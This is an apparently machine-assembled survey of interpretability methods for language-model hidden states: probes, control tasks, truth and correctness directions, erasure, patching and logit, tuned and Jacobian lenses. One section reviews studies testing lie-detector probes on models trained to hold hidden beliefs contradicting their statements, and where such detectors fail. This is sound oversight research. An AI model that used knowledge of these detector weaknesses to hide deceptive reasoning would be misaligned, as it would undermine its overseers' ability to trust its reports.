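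A linear probe can also miss information completely. Suppose a property holds when two numbers in the hidden state have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are "yes" and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are "no". No straight line separates the two groups, but a probe with one small hidden layer can, and so could an MLP inside the model. With real data it is harder to tell whether a nonlinear probe's advantage comes from the states or from its own capacity. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word attaches to in the sentence's grammar. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe, which is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the more accurate probe scored higher on the control task than on the real one, so its selectivity was −0.7, against 6.6 for the bilinear probe.

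For some properties, the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe hardly matters. *The Confidence Manifold* compared classifiers for the correctness of statements in nine models and found none that improved on a linear one. The signal occupied only three to eight dimensions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave open whether nonlinear probes for truth would generalise better to new kinds of statement.

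### Truth and negation

A probe can be simple and selective, have a short description length, and still track the wrong property. Truth is the best-studied case, because a working truth probe could serve as a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on hidden states from true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested each network on a subject it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA 30B and got similarly good results. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

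| Statements tested (accuracy, %) | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, with the original facts and negated company statements in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The probe's 37% is more informative than 50% would have been, because reversing its answers would make it right 63% of the time. It was detecting something that "not" leaves largely unchanged, perhaps whether the words in a statement usually belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do. Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that the probe found some feature that correlates with truth in the training data. They expect that training on more negations would produce better probes, but see no guarantee that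 those probes would work on other unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But success meant only an AUC above 0.5, and the probes had already seen the same facts in plain form. *Truth is universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier designed to address this failure. Probes can therefore handle negation, at least for short factual sentences and capable models.

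Wording alone does not explain the better probe results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers only on the word sequences in several well-known sets of true and false statements, and most did little better than chance. In two tests of transfer from one set to another, published truth probes did substantially better than these wording-only classifiers. The remaining alternative explanations are properties inside the model that usually accompany truth.

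A probe for correctness may be detecting recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, find that when a model answers wrongly by drawing on learned associations about the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers. Wrong answers without such associations form a separate cluster, and these are the errors that detectors catch. A probe may also be detecting the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) collected answers on which that judgement was wrong. In all 16 tests on new datasets, a direction meant to capture truth ranked these answers worse than chance, with AUCs from 0.21 to 0.49. Because the model's judgement is the opposite of the truth on these answers, the below-chance scores show that the direction was following the model's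 judgement.

That would help a lie detector, because a lie departs from what the speaker believes. But the evidence on lie detection is discouraging. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given in the same role. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Two kinds of probe that worked on prompted lies, and did better with more capable models, were much less accurate on these models. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 0.82 where chance is 0.5, but Cooney notes that the method of verifying the beliefs favored ones that appear in that reasoning.

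*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on a long philosophical tradition that explains representation through carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe shows that the hidden state carries information about truth, even if the probe works through a correlate. This is correct but limited, because smoke is informative about fire only where the two occur together. The states that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read were informative about truth in one way for plain sentences and in the opposite way for negated ones. Besides the requirements of information and use discussed earlier, Harding's definition of representation requires that the state be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* rejects that requirement as a test, but the requirement is still useful for truth probes. A state that represents what the model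 treats as true should be wrong whenever the model is wrong, and a researcher can check for that.

### The correctness-direction study

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong form of a related claim, that hidden states contain knowledge the model fails to express.

The method is a difference-of-means probe for multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 questions with known answers, the researchers ran the model on the question followed by each candidate answer, and saved the hidden state at the last token, scaled to length 1. They subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, and averaged the differences:

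δ = average over questions of [h(question, right answer) − average h(question, wrong answers)]

To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose state had the largest product with δ. The best layers were about 65 to 70% of the way through the models, except in the smallest Llama model, where the best layer was at 56%. Subtracting the states for wrong answers was essential. Subtracting the state for a blank answer instead gave a direction that mostly detected that some answer was present, and in the three smallest models, choosing with this direction was less accurate than choosing by the models' own probabilities.

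The baseline was log-probability scoring, which picks the candidate answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability given the question. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction beat this baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 29% with the baseline and 80% with the direction. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models held more information about correctness than their outputs used.

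That conclusion may have changed, since the study's listing now has a different title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. Even if it hasn't, the baseline is a reason to doubt it, because log-probability scoring never shows the model the alternatives and favors answers in common or predictable phrasing whether or not they are right. A fairer test would list the candidates in the prompt and let the model choose among them. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may be knowledge the model would express if asked that way.

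Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from the style of the answers. The wrong answers are popular misconceptions, to which a model trained on human text will tend to assign high probability, and the right answers are often cautious or deflating. Fifty examples might be enough to learn that style. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers would show how much of the gain style explains.

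Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions for different tasks using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In three of the five models, every pair among ARC-Challenge, biology questions and TruthfulQA had a cosine below 0.17, and the largest value in any model was 0.31. They concluded that models keep separate notions of correctness. The cosines alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.15 is a small but real overlap. Two estimates of the same direction, each from 50 noisy examples, would also have a cosine below 1.

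Their transfer tests are more convincing. In the three smallest models, the ARC-Challenge direction did better than log-probability scoring on biology and world history questions, but 11 to 27 points worse on choosing a sensible continuation of a passage. It also didn't help select among answers a model wrote freely to trivia questions, where accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, found a similar pattern. Directions learned from a broad set of trivia questions transferred best, though not to mathematics problems, and directions from some narrower sets seemed to rely on cues peculiar to those sets.

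*Conditional probing* (2021) provides a general test for knowledge beyond a baseline, which compares a probe given only the baseline information with one also given the hidden state. In 2026 studies that make such comparisons, hidden states usually add something, but often little. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the baseline was already nearly perfect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models, although no reading of the output could recover the rest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states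 improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 points over features of the prompt, which is within the noise. That paper's explanation is that a model's states must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model itself produces the refusal, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

The case for unexpressed knowledge is strongest for numerical facts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear models to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, and these often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The pattern held for language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers. The labels may have helped by supplying the likely range of values, but they cannot fully explain the result, because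 a linear model trained only on other statistics also gave better estimates than the written answers.

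## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Many probing studies go from the finding that a probe can decode a property to the claim that the model uses it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A probe predicts the property from hidden states, on new examples and better than suitable controls.
2. So the hidden states contain the property, or something that goes with it, in a form that is easy to extract.
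3. Training makes information easy to extract only if it helps the model do its task.
4. So the model uses the property.

Control tasks and description length help to justify the step from the first line to the second, but the third line is the weak point. It is plausible because training rewards a model only for its performance and a hidden state has limited room. Some evidence also supports it as a tendency. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, in which models' predictions agreed more with a property when the property was easier to extract. But he also cites Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who found a mismatch between the features that probes read best and the features that mattered when the model was trained further on the probing task. A tendency is not enough for the argument, because a researcher who has decoded one property wants to know whether the model uses that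 property.

### A property that cannot help

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes find a property even when it cannot help the model with its task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, the standard dataset, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense is the same in every pair, it cannot help a model tell the three answers apart. They made similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178). They trained models on each set and, for comparison, trained the same kinds of model on random MultiNLI samples of equal size, in which the property varied.

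The models predated transformers. One added up word vectors, and three were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. A probe with one hidden layer of 200 units was trained to predict the property from each model's vector for a sentence. The words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising them would not help. The table gives accuracies in percent for the recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Always guessing the most common answer would score 37 to 40% on the task and 50% on the probing test.

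| Property | Task, property varied in training | Task, property fixed | Probe, property varied | Probe, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 63.5 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 64.2 | 66.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 66.2 | 67.1 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost as well when the property was useless for the task. Across all four models and three properties, holding the property constant never lowered a probe's score by more than 2.7 points.

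Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the models started with, which already encoded grammar learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy on this network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy fell less for subject number (76.5% to 67.7%) and object number (72.3% to 63.9%). A high probe score may therefore partly reflect earlier training as well as the task under study. Even with random starting vectors, probe accuracy stayed well above 50%, whether or not the property varied in the training data.

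The automatic rules used to filter by tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some pairs in other tenses probably remained. A second experiment avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The researchers then varied the size of the network's state from 10 to 600 units. Task accuracy hardly changed, but the probes did worse on the smaller networks, which suggests that networks retain useless information when they have room for it. Current language models have more room, with thousands of numbers in each hidden state.

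These results refute the third line as a general rule, but they do not show that any particular property in a language model goes unused. The design is hard to repeat with a language model because almost any property of a text helps to predict some next word, so researchers rely on intervening in trained models.

### Removing a property by repeated projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reason that if a model uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once its hidden states no longer reveal them. To remove a property, they train a linear probe for it and delete what the probe reads. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new state is

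h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The plural probe in the toy model had weights (0, 0, 1), so removing its direction turns (2, 0.5, 3) into (2, 0.5, 0). Version A of the model ignores the third number and still outputs "cat", while the output of version B, which uses that number, changes from "dog" to "cat". The removal therefore distinguishes the two versions.

With several labels, the probe has a weight matrix W with one row per label, and the projection is

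h′ = (I − W⁺W) h

where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix. The probe's weights now give zero for every state. A newly trained probe can often still find the property along other directions, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

Any large change to a hidden state may worsen the model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They worked on the last layer of BERT, which predicts a word with 94% accuracy when that word is visible in the input. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

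| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
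| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest counterexample to the idea that a model uses whatever a probe can decode. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information from the last layer does not harm word prediction. This result covers only the last step of the computation, because only word prediction follows the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

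Part-of-speech information does matter to BERT's predictions. With 12 tags, removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. In a version of the test where BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, accuracy fell mainly on function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some cases, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

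The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest by listing them among the important properties. Removing these relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Accuracy on the hidden-word test was 4.7% in both cases, so by the study's own rule this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

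Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly perfect to reach significance. They also appear to have ranked the properties by raw loss of accuracy, which depends heavily on how many directions the procedure removed. Subtracting the loss from random removal gives a rank correlation of about 0.58 from the same table, which is not significant either. The phrase boundaries show that a high probe score does not guarantee use, but six properties are too few to show that probe scores and use are unrelated.

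### Erasure in one step

Repeated projection removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label. To erase a property from linear view, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The formula that does so with the smallest average squared change is

r(h) = h − S⁺QS(h − μ)

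Here μ is the average of all the states. The matrix S "whitens" the states, rescaling them so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated. Q keeps only the directions in which the average state differs between labels, and S⁺ reverses the whitening.

The toy model has two plural states, (2, 0.5, 3) and (−2, 0.5, 3), and two singular states, (2, 0.5, −1) and (−2, 0.5, −1). The plural and singular averages differ only in the third number, which is 3 for plural and −1 for singular. The formula sets that number to 1, the overall average, in all four states and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

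*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. Its new method removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360 and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. Erasing parts of speech by repeated projection harmed word prediction most at layer 6. Erasing them with the new method had little effect before layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore have been a side effect of removing so many dimensions. Linear probes decode parts of speech best from layers earlier than 11, so the layer where a property is easiest to decode need not be the layer where it has the most effect.

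The new method changes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them. An older method, which also equalises the averages but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods hide the same property from linear classifiers, so more than half of the older method's effect probably came from damage to other information.

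Even the new method does some unintended damage. Using it to remove part-of-speech information from Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than 2.66. Some of the damage probably occurs because the later layers receive states unlike any they received in training.

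### What erasure misses and what it takes along

Giving the "yes" and "no" states equal averages prevents a linear classifier from telling them apart, but a language model's layers are nonlinear and may still be able to. In the earlier example, where a property holds when two numbers have the same sign, both groups of states already average (0, 0). The formula therefore leaves them unchanged, and an MLP could still detect the property perfectly.

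*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose that on some direction the "no" states all score 0, while three "yes" states score −1 and a fourth scores 3. Both groups average 0, but three of the four "yes" states score below every "no" state, so reversing the score gives an AUC of 0.75.

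Models can use traces of a property that remain after it is erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers had recovered most of what the erasure hid. If erasing a property has no effect on the output, the model may still be using it in a form that the erasure missed.

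Erasure can also remove too much. Like a probe, it works from labelled examples, and it deletes whatever correlates with the label in those examples. For instance, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so erasing the role also erases some information about position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed much other information. The check is lenient because a retrained layer can learn to make up for other losses. Supplying labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

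### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching avoids deletion by copying in values from another run, as in the Eiffel Tower example. To test one direction, researchers copy only the component along a unit vector v from run A into run B:

patched h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as it would if the property had changed, even when the model doesn't store the property along v. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third number, since the second is always 0 and the output doesn't use the first.

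Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two numbers changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third number would also make the output 5, but this patch leaves that number unchanged. It uses a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which never varies in a normal run.

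Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The right answer doesn't depend on which name comes first, but the model internally uses the order of the names to direct its attention to the right one. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 plays little role in this task. The researchers trained a direction inside that MLP so that patching along it would make the model favor the wrong name. They then measured how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch closed, where 100% means the scores are equal on average.

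| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects, though the "ignored" part there is only approximated, using the three attention components that matter most for the task. Inside the MLP, the trained direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it disappears when the ignored part is removed, and replacing the whole vector slightly strengthens the model's prediction of the right name. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They consider the residual stream safer for such tests because all updates at a token position pass through it, which is reassuring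 for work on hidden states as defined here.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test of dropping the ignored part would also reject the third number in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Dropping the part of that direction that cancels out in the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In a further experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not generalize to other facts.

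Wu and colleagues are right that the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is not conclusive. The whole-vector patch is better evidence because it inserts only values that the MLP produces in normal runs, and it had no effect in the intended direction. The MLP may still contain two signals about name order that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible as a general explanation, since they expect such directions in every MLP that lies between two communicating components. The two groups also agree on the facts about this task. In Wu and colleagues' replication, a single direction in the residual stream switched the name in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP.

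The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as use. If use means having an effect in ordinary runs, then a patch that depends on creating combinations of values that never otherwise occur shows only what the model could do. Patching can also make a part that the model does use look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup components that are normally inactive but take over when an intervention disables another component.

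### Training a probe on the result of an intervention

A probe usually learns a label that describes the text, such as tense, and a separate experiment has to show whether the model uses that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead labels each hidden state by the result of an intervention. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer each of 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with only an answer. They then took the late-layer hidden state at each token of the reasoning and copied it over the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

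Averaged across tasks, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Linear probes predicted the label on new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The weakest probe, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, was at chance, with an AUC of 0.52. Probes trained on one task and tested on another beat chance in 587 of 600 task pairs for each model, but the average AUC fell to 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen.

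This design answers one objection to ordinary probing, which is that a hidden state can reveal a verb's tense without affecting the output. A recovering state has, by definition, produced a correct answer when inserted. The term "recovering" somewhat overstates the effect, though, because Llama's answer-only prompt was already right 46% of the time without any patch, and a typical patch made the answers much worse. "Failed" also covers runs in which the model gave no readable answer, so the probe may partly be predicting whether a state disrupts the run.

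The label also applies to the whole state, while a probe reads one direction in it, and training the probe doesn't ensure that this direction produces the effect. The probes' weights pointed well away from the difference between the average recovering state and the average failed one, with median cosines of about 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. A classifier can give weight to some numbers in the state just because they help cancel noise in others. To show that the probe's direction matters, researchers would need to change the state along it and count the correct answers.

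A successful patch shows that the state was enough to produce the right answer in another prompt, but not that the model used the state during its original reasoning. How the state produced the answer is also unclear. The patch for Llama was at layer 29 of 32, where a hidden state largely determines the next token. If that token begins a calculation, the model may work out the answer in writing. Typing the same token into the answer-only run, without a patch, would show how much the hidden state adds beyond that token.

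Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. For each question, the researchers built a direction from the averages of its recovering and failed states, and turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning. On school mathematics problems, its average output rose from about one token to 39. The comparison with step-by-step reasoning is unfair because the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46% for Llama and fell from 52% to 50% for Qwen. A probe also uses one direction for all the questions in a task, so that direction may well predict which states will lead to correct answers without being able to produce those answers.

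## How do lenses turn a hidden state into a token distribution, and what can they reveal?

A probe learns from labels that somebody supplies, even when the labels record the results of interventions. A lens takes its weights from the model itself or from the model's outputs. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for linear lenses. For a hidden state h,

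lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

U is the unembedding matrix, which the lens borrows from the model unchanged. The lens also borrows the norm step, the rescaling that the toy model left out. In many current models it is

norm(z) = Gz / r(z)

Here r(z) is the root mean square of the entries of z, and G multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The matrix A and the vector b map a state from an earlier layer into the last layer's coordinates. The three main lenses differ only in A and b.

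| Lens | A | b | Source of A and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity matrix | 0 | none needed |
| Tuned lens | one matrix per layer | one vector per layer | training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | one matrix J per layer | 0 | average derivative of the final-layer states |

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The identity matrix leaves a vector unchanged, so the logit lens treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. At the last layer, this returns the model's own output. Slightly earlier, it is a good approximation, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and few additions remain. There is less reason to expect it to work further back. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a middle layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation,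 since only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the translation. For each layer, training adjusts A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v, P is the model's final distribution and Q is the lens's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Any text can serve as training data, because the model's own output takes the place of a label.

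The drawback is that A and b together have about 16.8 million parameters per layer for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Pettyjohn and colleagues therefore restrict A to the identity plus a correction built from two much smaller matrices. In GPT-2 Small, a version with a sixth of the weights gave the same top token as the full tuned lens 89% of the time at the last layer and 70% on average across layers. The smaller size let them fit 482 lenses to LLaMA-3.3-70B, including lenses for the outputs of attention and of the MLPs.

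The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. It relies on a matrix of derivatives, M, called the Jacobian. If the hidden state at position t changes by a small amount δ, the final-layer state at the same position, or at a later position t′, changes by roughly Mδ. The entry in row i and column j of M is the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes as the j-th number of the hidden state changes.

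M differs from prompt to prompt and from one pair of positions to another. In a single prompt it mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model produce some word with the particular use that this context makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

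Setting J to the identity gives the logit lens. Including later positions matters because a concept may lead to a word several tokens later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although as few as ten were enough to outperform the other two lenses. Each text takes one run of the model, plus one backward pass for every number in the hidden state. Once J is computed, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

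The details of the average vary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code skips the first 16 positions of each text, whose states have unusual statistics. The code also sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them as the formula does, but this changes only the overall scale of J, which the norm step removes.

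In version A of the toy model, the remaining layer adds nothing, so J is the identity. In version B, the layer adds the third number to the second, so J has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and it turns h = (2, 0.5, 3) into (2, 3.5, 3). The Jacobian lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.81 in version B, as the model does, whereas the logit lens favors "cat". Unlike the logit lens and the plural probe, the Jacobian lens distinguishes the two versions, because computing a derivative amounts to making a very small intervention. The Jacobian lens is exact here only because the toy layer is linear. In a real model, J is an average of many different matrices.

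### One linear probe per token

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) rearranges the formula for the Jacobian lens to show the score of a single token. If u_v is the row of the unembedding matrix for token v, the score is

score(v) = (d_v · h) / r(Jh), where d_v = Jᵀ G u_v

The divisor r(Jh) is the same for every token, so it does not affect their ranking. The remaining term, d_v · h, is the dot product of a weight vector and the hidden state, which is also how a linear probe computes its score. A lens is therefore a collection of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens uses G u_v as the weights. The tuned lens uses Aᵀ G u_v and adds a constant for each token, which corresponds to a probe's bias.

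In version B of the toy model, the Jacobian lens has the weights (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0, 0) for "car". The plural signal in the third number now counts toward "dog", as it does in the model. Gurnee and colleagues also use the Jacobian lens's weights for a single token as a probe, to test whether a particular concept is present.

Lenses need no labels or preset question because their weights come from the model or its outputs. The worry behind control tasks, that a probe may memorise the answers, does not apply to the logit and Jacobian lenses, which have no weights fitted to the answers. The tuned lens does have fitted weights, and these can learn to anticipate what later layers will compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of b, which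 is the same for every hidden state. Its better predictions at those layers therefore reveal almost nothing about the state being read.

Every lens in this family still has the limits of a linear probe, so no token's weights could detect the same-sign property from the earlier example. Each lens also has a fixed set of directions, one per token, so a concept such as photosynthesis has no direction of its own because Claude's vocabulary splits the word into several tokens.

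Without labels, a lens's ranked list of tokens also lacks the error rate that a labelled test set gives a probe. Researchers usually bring labels back to measure a lens's reliability or improve it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey called the J++-lens. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight resulting matrices with weights fitted on tasks whose intermediate answers are known.

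### Concepts that nobody asked about

Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To continue correctly, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the Jacobian lens readout at intermediate layers.

In multi-step arithmetic, a lens can show several such steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the rank of all three numbers at the last token of the prompt. None was near the top in the first third of the layers. The three then rose together until about 71% of the way through the model, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.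 By copying activations between runs, the researchers found that the layers where each number surfaced were also the ones that mattered for computing it.

The readouts can also concern something other than the text the model is producing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked close below it. When the side task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the same position showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". Other readouts suggested that the model had noticed a bug in code or a prompt injection in a search result.

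The lenses differ in how much of this they recover. On a prompt whose answer is "red", the color of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward and ranked "Mars" lower. This is consistent with its training, which rewarded matching the output rather than showing the steps that lead to it.

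Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, misspelled words and the first line of a rhyming couplet. They measured how often the concept appeared near the top of the readout at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. The concept almost never appeared near the top of its readout on two of the sets, where the next token was only a period or a line break.

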